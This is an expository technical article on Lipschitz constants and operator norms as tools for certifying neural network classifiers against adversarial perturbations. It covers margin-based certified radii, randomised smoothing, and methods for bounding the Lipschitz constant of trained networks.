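# Lipschitz constants and operator norms as guarantees of neural network robustness

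## Adversarial perturbations, operator norms and Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, so a small enough constant can be used to prove that no small change to a given input will alter the network's answer. The corresponding number for a matrix is its operator norm, the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can lengthen a vector. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the operator norms of the layers can be used to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Researchers use these quantities to certify classifiers against deliberate tampering and to bound a trained network's error on new data. They also use them as penalties during training.

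Most of this work concerns networks that classify images. Such a network takes an image as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix of trained weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

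### The size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, intended to cause a wrong prediction. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and on images the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are fairly large. Good accuracy on randomly noisy images is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker.

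"Small" needs a measure. Write the perturbation as a vector $\delta$ with one entry for each of the $d$ numbers in the image. Two norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry.

In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ = 3,072. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, so one step of the original scale becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every one of the 3,072 values by up to eight steps. An ℓ2 limit of 36/255, about 0.14, restricts the combined size of the changes across the whole image. For example,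 the attacker can move one value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each.

A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly twelve times the ℓ2 limit of 36/255, so accuracy figures at the two limits are not comparable.

Both numbers are conventions. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes 8/255 as the standard limit for evaluating defences on CIFAR-10. The 36/255 figure goes back at least to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), in which Wong, Schmidt and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the volume of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Their conversion, $\epsilon_2=\sqrt{d/\pi}\,\epsilon_\infty$, gives 36/255 if $d$ is 1,024, the number of pixels, but about 63/255 if $d$ is 3,072, the number of colour values. *LipNeXt* (2026) still reports results at 36/255 and its multiples 72/255 and 108/255.

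### From one matrix to a whole network

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

On the number line, $3t$ has Lipschitz constant 3 and $\sin t$ has constant 1, while $t^2$ has none because its slope is unbounded. The constant also depends on the input and output norms, which can differ. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, therefore attach both norms to the symbol when they differ. Below, both norms are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

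For a matrix $W$, the operator norm is

$$\|W\|=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Wv\|}{\|v\|}.$$

With Euclidean length on both sides it goes by the name of spectral norm and equals the largest singular value of $W$, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. Here is a small case by hand:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

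The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are 45 and 5, so the spectral norm of $W$ is $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$. The vector (1, 1) attains this norm, since it has length $\sqrt2$ and $W$ sends it to (3, 9), which has length $\sqrt{90}$. The eigenvalues of $W$ are 3 and 5, so they understate the maximum stretch in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row, here 4 + 5 = 9.

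A linear layer computes $f(x)=Wx+b$. The bias cancels when we subtract two outputs, so $f(x)-f(x')=W(x-x')$. Since $x-x'$ can be any vector, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of $W$. A convolution, which slides a small filter over an image, is also a linear map, so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of the large matrix that acts on the whole image, not the norm of the small filter.

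The usual nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If two numbers $a$ and $b$ are both positive, ReLU preserves the distance between them. If neither is positive, both become zero and so does the distance. If only $a$ is positive, the distance falls from $a-b$ to $a$, or stays the same when $b$ is zero. Since no entry of a difference vector ever grows, neither does its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and since the distance sometimes stays the same, ReLU's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues correct the constant for the sigmoid function to 1/4 and the constant for softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, to 1/2. Earlier papers had put both at 1, which is a valid upper bound but looser than necessary.

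Now chain two functions, first $f$ with constant $L_f$, then $g$ with constant $L_g$. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\|\le L_g\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L_gL_f\|x-x'\|.$$

Repeat this through $K$ linear layers with ReLU between them, and the result is the product bound:

$$L\le\|W_K\|\cdot\|W_{K-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\|.$$

The product of the layer norms is an upper bound and generally not the exact constant, since the direction that one layer stretches most need not be a direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if the matrix above is followed by a ReLU and a second layer that subtracts the second entry from the first, the second layer has norm $\sqrt2$ and the product bound is $\sqrt{90}\approx 9.49$. This network is small enough to compute the constant exactly. ReLU can pass or block each of the two entries, which gives four linear pieces, and the steepest has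 gradient (−4, −5), so the exact constant is about 6.40. The gap is usually much larger for large trained networks.

The same reasoning works for any differentiable network. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at one point, and the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs. This supremum is hard to compute, and the product bound avoids computing it by using only the weights. The bound requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note that standard layers do, except for the attention layers of transformers, which multiply functions of the input by each other and so, like $t^2$, can grow arbitrarily steep.

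### The first bounds on instability

The use of operator norms to analyse adversarial robustness dates from the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to images could make deep classifiers err. Biggio and colleagues had independently shown in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks in much the same way. To account for the instability, Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a composition of layers, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer by its operator norm, took that of ReLU as 1, and multiplied these bounds to obtain one for the whole network.

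"Intriguing properties of neural networks" computes the layer bounds for the image classifier AlexNet, which multiply to about 793,000, ignoring its normalisation layers. The paper notes that a small product rules out adversarial examples near an input that the network classifies clearly, but a large one does not prove that any exist. The true Lipschitz constant may be much lower than the product, so 793,000 is compatible with both a fragile network and a fairly sturdy one. The paper showed by experiment that real networks are fragile.

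### Training against attacks

The most widely used defence does not compute norms. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained on examples from a fast one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form as a min-max problem:

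$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label of $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, which is high when the network does badly. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, which the trainer chooses to keep that worst-case loss low.

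Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the ℓ∞ version, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The attack starts from a random point in the allowed ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest point inside, and the next step starts there. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed image as it would on an ordinary one.

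Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Since the same network did worse against more thorough attacks, each figure under attack is an upper estimate of its robustness.

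When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD comes close to the worst case. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points of much higher loss could exist. This is reasonable evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack would not reduce accuracy further. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe that stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic defences in the literature. Adversarial training has held up better than most. According to Brau and colleagues, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had reached 74% by 2026, though there is also no proof that this figure would hold against stronger attacks.

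### Robust and provably robust

A classifier is robust at an input $x$, for a radius $\epsilon$, if every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ receives the same prediction. It is provably robust there if someone can establish this by computation. Whether a classifier is robust and whether anyone can verify it are separate questions. An adversarially trained network may resist every possible attack at $x$ without anyone being able to prove it. For a linear classifier with two classes, a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest point where the prediction flips, but that distance may be tiny. A network can also be provably robust at an input it misclassifies, because the proof covers only the stability of the prediction.

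There are several ways to prove robustness. Exact verification uses a constraint solver to decide whether any perturbation within the limit changes the prediction. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so exact verification becomes impractical for large ones. Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and certifies a radius for that vote, with a high probability that the user sets in advance. A Lipschitz bound and the logits from a single pass through the network are enough to compute a certified radius, without a solver or sampling at prediction time. This method is conservative, so an input may be robust even when the bound is too loose to certify it.

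These distinctions lead to different ways of scoring a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a particular set of attacks. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at $\epsilon$ is the share that it classifies correctly and for which it also has a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$, meaning a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. The true robust accuracy is usually impossible to compute, but for the same network, norm and $\epsilon$ it has to lie between the last two:

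$$\text{CRA}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, the best available attack succeeds on 25 of those 80, and certificates cover another 40. The network's true robust accuracy on the test images is then between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower one.

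CRA depends on the radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% clean accuracy whose CRA falls from 70.6% at 36/255 to 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. High clean accuracy also does not guarantee high CRA. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports two CIFAR-10 networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. One reaches 91.5% clean accuracy with a CRA of 0% at 36/255, and the other reaches 74% with a CRA of 64.3%. Since both networks have the same Lipschitz bound, the difference in CRA comes from how far each one separates the correct class's logit from the highest other logit.

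## How a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius

A classifier changes its prediction only when another logit overtakes the highest one. The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the logits can change as the input changes, so an attacker must move the input some minimum distance to change the prediction. That distance depends on the Lipschitz constant and on the margin, which is the highest logit's lead over the next highest and can be computed in one pass through the network.

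### The margin theorem

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of logits for an input $x$, let $c$ be the predicted class, and let the margin be

$$M(x)=F_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}F_j(x).$$

Suppose the Lipschitz constant of $F$ is at most $L$, with ℓ2 norms on both sides. Then the network still predicts $c$ at $x+\delta$ whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), and the argument is short. Pick any rival class $j$. Write $a$ for the change in the logit of $c$ when the attacker adds $\delta$, and $b$ for the change in the logit of $j$. Both are entries of the vector $F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, so

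$$a^2+b^2\le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The lead of $c$ over $j$ changes by $a-b$. Because $(a-b)^2+(a+b)^2=2(a^2+b^2)$, it follows that

$$|a-b|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

At $x$, the score of class $c$ exceeds every other class's score by at least $M(x)$. If $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|_2 < M(x)$, all of these gaps stay positive under the perturbation $\delta$, so $c$ still has the highest score.

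The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because the Lipschitz constant bounds the Euclidean norm of the combined change in the logits by $L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead shrinks most when the winning logit falls and the rival rises by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$ each, for a total of $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|_2$. Changing only the winning logit would shrink the lead by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, and the bound doesn't allow both logits to change by that full amount. No factor smaller than $\sqrt2$ works for all networks. For example, a network with a single input number $t$ and logits $t/\sqrt2$ and $-t/\sqrt2$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and, at a positive $t$, margin $\sqrt2\,t$. The theorem therefore certifies a radius of $t$, which is exactly the distance to the point where the prediction flips.

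Luo and colleagues prove the general form, with the ℓp norm on both the inputs and the logits:

$$\|\delta\|_p<\frac{M(x)}{2^{1-1/p}\,L_p}.$$

The factor is 1 for ℓ1, $\sqrt2$ for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm limits each logit separately, so both logits can move by the full amount. $L_p$ has to be the Lipschitz constant in the same norm. An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but with a much smaller radius, because changing all $d$ values of an image by $r$ gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\sqrt d\,r$. On 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036.

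### Margin and slope together

With $L=1$, a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, and certifying the customary radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. With $L=100$, certifying 36/255 requires a margin of about 20. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness.

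Brau and colleagues illustrate this by mapping the margin of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier with no constraint on its Lipschitz constant, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. By the formula, that radius corresponds to a margin of 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. The ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100.

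Wrong predictions also get certificates. If a network with $L=1$ mistakes a cat for a dog with a margin of 1, it will classify every image within 0.707 of that one as a dog. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at prediction time. The certificate also doesn't cover changes that are large in the chosen norm but make no difference to a person. For example, brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by three of its 255 steps moves the image by about 0.65 in ℓ2, well outside a radius of 0.24.

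A deployed network may receive an image that has already been perturbed. If the image's certified radius is at least $\epsilon$ and the attacker moved it by no more than $\epsilon$, the clean original lies inside the certified ball and has the same prediction. A system can therefore refuse to answer whenever the certified radius is below $\epsilon$. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson do this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) by adding an output for "no certified answer".

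Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, run the argument in reverse. For an attack to succeed, the original class must first lose its lead of $M(x)$, and the new class must then build up a lead of its own. The total change is at most $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|_2$, so

$$M(x+\delta)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2-M(x).$$

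A successful attack with a small perturbation thus always ends at a small margin. Given a valid $L$, rejecting every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ catches all successful attacks of size up to $\epsilon$, but also rejects any clean images with margins that small. Ordinary pretrained networks have no $L$ small enough to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues substitute an estimate made near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the limit, but the proof covered only 62–82% of those attacks. At $\epsilon=0.5$, one detector also wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% after adversarial training of the classifier.

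### A separate constant for each pair of classes

A single $L$ allows for any two logits moving apart at the maximum rate. Often they can't, because the network computes the logits of similar classes from much the same features, so a change to the input that raises the logit for "dog" tends to raise the logit for "cat" as well.

One refinement is to bound each logit separately. If $K_i$ is a Lipschitz constant for logit $i$ alone, the lead of $c$ over $j$ shrinks at a rate of at most $K_c+K_j$. This still assumes that the winner falls as fast as it can while the rival rises as fast as it can. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version, which bounds the difference $F_c-F_j$ directly by a constant $K_{cj}$. The certified radius is then

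$$\min_{j\neq c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{K_{cj}}.$$

The minimum is over all rivals, because the runner-up is not necessarily the class that an attacker can reach soonest.

These constants cost little to compute when the last layer is linear. Let $w_i$ be the row of its weight matrix that produces logit $i$, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues use

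$$K_{cj}=L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_c-w_j\|_2.$$

This is at most $\sqrt2$ times the product of $L_{\text{sub}}$ and the last layer's spectral norm, and it is much smaller when the two rows are similar. Suppose $L_{\text{sub}}=1$ and the last layer's rows are (1, 0.2) for "cat", (1, −0.2) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "truck", which gives a spectral norm of $\sqrt3$. Suppose also that the network predicts "cat", with a lead of 0.2 over "dog" and 1.5 over "truck".

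| Rival | Lead | Radius from one constant for the network | Radius from one constant per class | Radius from one constant per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| truck | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The certified radius is the smaller entry in each column, so pairwise constants raise it from 0.08 to 0.50 for the same network and input. The gain comes almost entirely from the "dog" row, where the two weight vectors differ by only 0.4.

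### Local constants

A global Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest place anywhere in the input space, even if no real image lies near it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved a guarantee that depends only on the slope near the input. Write $m_j$ for the lead of $c$ over a rival $j$ at $x$. Choose a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, and let $S_j(R)$ be the steepest slope of that lead inside the ball:

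$$S_j(R)=\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\big\|\nabla(F_c-F_j)(y)\big\|_q.$$

Here $1/p+1/q=1$, so that $q=2$ for ℓ2 and $q=1$ for ℓ∞. The ball then certifies the radius

$$r(R)=\min\Big(R,\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{m_j}{S_j(R)}\Big),$$

and the guarantee uses whichever $R$ makes $r(R)$ largest. The proof follows the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Along it, the lead changes by the integral of the gradient difference in the direction of $\delta$, and that integral cannot exceed the largest gradient difference in the ball times the length of $\delta$.

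The certified radius is capped at $R$ because the slope bound holds only inside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may include steeper regions. Suppose there is one rival class and the lead is 1. Let the largest gradient difference be 2 within a distance of 0.2, 2.5 within 0.4, and 4 within 0.6. Dividing the lead by these slopes gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and capping each at its $R$ gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. The best of the three balls therefore certifies a radius of 0.4. If the steepest slope anywhere is 10, the global constant certifies only 0.1.

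Hein and Andriushchenko's proof assumes continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) relaxes that assumption to Lipschitz continuity.

The practical benefit of a local constant is less clear. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global constant would mostly measure the transitions. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds from layer norms, but that factor reflects both the advantage of a local constant and the looseness of the global estimate.

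Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate the looseness that comes from how the global bound is computed from the looseness that comes from using global rather than local slopes. On a small network trained in the ordinary way, their upper bound on the global constant was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Moving from global to local slopes gained only a further factor of 1.13. After training for large certified radii, the two factors were 1.42 and 1.02. These are estimates, because a search can miss the steepest slope, but they suggest that the global bound was loose mainly because of how it was computed. Leino and colleagues found more room for local methods in their own networks, where the steepest slope found near a test image averaged 6% to 35% of the global bound, depending on the dataset.

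Leino and colleagues also prove that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius $\epsilon$, there is a classifier that makes the same predictions on those inputs and that a global constant certifies at the same radius. Any two of the inputs with different predictions must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, because otherwise their certified balls would overlap. The new classifier gives every point the class of the nearest input in the set, with a score equal to the point's distance from the class boundary. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and each original input lies more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them all. However, training may not find this classifier.

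### When the certificate equals the true distance

That construction is an example of a signed distance function. A two-class classifier can use a single score $s$ that is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the decision boundary. If $s$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $|s(x)|$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the boundary, so $|s(x)|$ is a certified radius. (There is no $\sqrt2$ because $s$ is already a difference of two logits.) This radius is smaller than the true distance whenever the score rises more slowly than distance between the boundary and $x$. Brau and colleagues call models in which $|s(x)|$ equals the true distance signed distance classifiers. For these models, the certified radius is the length of the smallest successful attack.

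Every two-class classifier has a signed distance function, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves directly that this function is 1-Lipschitz. If $x$ and $y$ have the same prediction, a path from $x$ to the other class can go through $y$ and then take the shortest route from there, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most $\|x-y\|_2$. If their predictions differ, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most $\|x-y\|_2$. Any two-class decision rule is therefore compatible, in principle, with a 1-Lipschitz score and exact certificates.

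A linear classifier comes close to this without special training. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is exact for such a classifier, even with many classes, because its gradient differences are the same everywhere. For neural networks, *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) proposes to learn the function from data. The task is to decide whether an input belongs to one known class, as in anomaly detection. The method trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate samples of that class from artificial samples that fill the rest of the space, with a gap of $2\epsilon$ between them. The training loss rewards the largest difference in score that the Lipschitz constraint allows, which pushes the slope towards 1. The trained network only approximates the signed distance, so its certificates, though still valid, are somewhat smaller than the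 true distance.

### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

Randomised smoothing puts no constraint on the network's weights, but its certificate follows from the same argument. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier predicts class $i$ for $x$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest $p_i(x)$.

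Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. Brau and colleagues build on the fact that the transformed score

$$G_i(x)=\Phi^{-1}(p_i(x))$$

is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz whatever the base classifier is. A flat decision boundary shows where this rate comes from. If $x$ lies at distance $t$ inside the region for class $i$, the noisy copy stays in that region with probability $\Phi(t/\sigma)$. The transformed score is then $t/\sigma$, which changes by $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Regions of any other shape cannot make the transformed score change faster.

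Let $A$ be the most probable class and $B$ the runner-up. Each transformed score moves at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, so the lead of $A$ over $B$ shrinks at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$. The factor is 2 rather than $\sqrt2$ because the bound applies to each score separately, as with per-class constants. Dividing the lead by this rate gives

$$\frac{G_A(x)-G_B(x)}{2/\sigma}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

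which is the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.84$ and $p_B=0.16$, the radius is about 0.25. More noise would enlarge the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the base classifier's task harder.

Smoothing takes more computation than a Lipschitz certificate, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so smoothing estimates it from random samples. Leino and colleagues report that certifying one input can take as many as 100,000 samples, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs a single pass. Users typically allow a failure probability of 0.1% per input, which permits about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000. A Lipschitz certificate has no such failure probability, provided that $L$ is a true upper bound. However, smoothing works with any base classifier,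 including one whose Lipschitz constant is very large.

### Segmentation and text

The margin argument also applies to semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. Each pixel has its own logits and margin, and so its own certified radius. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) also bound the number of pixels whose predicted class a single perturbation can change.

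Their bound treats the logits of all pixels as one long vector, which can move by at most $L\epsilon$. Changing a pixel with certified radius $R_k$ uses at least $LR_k$ of that movement. Different pixels have different logits, so the squares add up, and an attack can change a set of pixels only if

$$\sum_k R_k^2\le\epsilon^2.$$

The largest number of pixels an attack could change is the number of squared radii that can be added, starting from the smallest, without the sum exceeding $\epsilon^2$. For example, if five pixels each have a radius of 0.06, an attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ might change any one of them, but it cannot change three at once, because three squared radii sum to 0.0108 and $\epsilon^2$ is 0.01. When bounding accuracy, pixels that are misclassified before any attack count as having radius zero.

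On street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, this method guaranteed that 81.8% of pixels would stay correct at $\epsilon=0.1$, in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an unconstrained network gave 83.1% in about a minute. At $\epsilon=0.17$ smoothing had a larger lead, 84.8% to 77.3%. The Lipschitz bound is conservative here because it allows for every movement of the logits within $L\epsilon$, including many that no change to the image can produce. When Massena and colleagues applied the bound to polyps in endoscopy images, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels under a perturbation of size 0.1.

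Text requires a different input distance because a sentence has no meaningful ℓ2 norm. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It obeys the triangle inequality, and the margin argument requires only a bound on how much the lead can change per unit of distance. If the lead is 2.5 and one edit changes it by at most 1, two edits can lower it by at most 2, so they cannot change the prediction.

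*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gave the first method for computing a Lipschitz constant in edit distance for convolutional text classifiers. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which makes the whole classifier 1-Lipschitz. It can then certify a text in a single pass, about 10,000 times faster than earlier verification methods. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it correctly classified 38.8% of the test articles with a guarantee against any one edit, and 13.9% with a guarantee against any two.

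## Computing an upper bound for a trained network

A Lipschitz certificate is valid only if its $L$ is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant, and it is useful only if $L$ is not much larger. The product bound always meets the first condition but often fails the second. Take two layers with a ReLU between them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

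Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. However, the first layer doubles one entry and halves the other, and the second layer undoes both. The ReLU between them doesn't change this, because multiplying by a positive factor has the same effect before a ReLU as after it. The network therefore computes the ReLU of its input, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. With ten such pairs in sequence and a ReLU after each layer, the product bound exceeds a million, while the true constant is still 1.

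### Sources of the gap

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists this kind of rescaling, dead neurons and biases among the weaknesses of the product bound. A dead neuron outputs the same value for every input, so its weights can raise a layer's norm without affecting the output. The product bound also ignores biases, even though they influence which neurons can be active at the same time.

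Misalignment between the directions that successive layers stretch most also makes the product bound loose. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated this effect for wide layers that each stretch one random direction far more than any other. At best, the activation aligns two such directions to an overlap of about $1/\pi$. The product bound is then too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. This is an idealised case because trained layers are not random.

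Scaman and Virmaux also measured the gap on small trained networks with two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33.0 and the grid search found 6.56. With ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1.

Their own method, SeqLip, splits the network at its activation layers. For each one, it finds the pattern of active and inactive neurons that lets the neighbouring matrices stretch a vector most, then multiplies the results. It can try every pattern for layers of up to about 20 neurons, but needs a greedy search for wider ones. SeqLip reduced the ten-layer bound from 19,248 to 2,463, and the product bound for a version of AlexNet with different weights from the one Szegedy and colleagues analysed from 36 million to about 5.5 million. The AlexNet figure is not a guaranteed upper bound because, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019)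 point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, a greedy search can miss the worst pattern and give a result below the true constant.

### The exact constant is NP-hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is below a given number, even for a network with only two linear layers. To see where the difficulty comes from, take a network with one output that adds up its hidden neurons:

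$$f(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

At inputs where exactly the neurons in a set $S$ are active, the gradient is the sum of the vectors $w_i$ for the neurons in $S$. If all the $w_i$ are linearly independent, every set of neurons is exactly the active set for some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the $w_i$. The square of the sum's length is a convex quadratic function of the on/off choices, and maximising such functions over those choices is NP-hard. A hundred neurons have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Practical methods therefore compute upper bounds, and they differ in how much of the network they consider at once.

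### The norm of one layer

The product bound requires the spectral norm of each layer, which is usually computed by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces $v$ with $W^\top Wv$ scaled to length 1, and returns $\|Wv\|$. Each step amplifies the component of $v$ along the direction that $W$ stretches most, relative to the other components. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.7082$, starting from (1, 0) gives estimates of 5, 6.672 and 6.7078 after zero, one and two steps.

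These estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because each one is the factor by which the matrix stretches a particular vector, and the norm is the largest such factor. Stopping early therefore gives an $L$ that is slightly too small and a certified radius that is slightly too large. A bad starting point can make the error much larger. From (1, −1), power iteration on the same matrix stays at 2.24 forever in exact arithmetic. A random start avoids this with probability 1, but convergence is still slow if the two largest singular values are close together.

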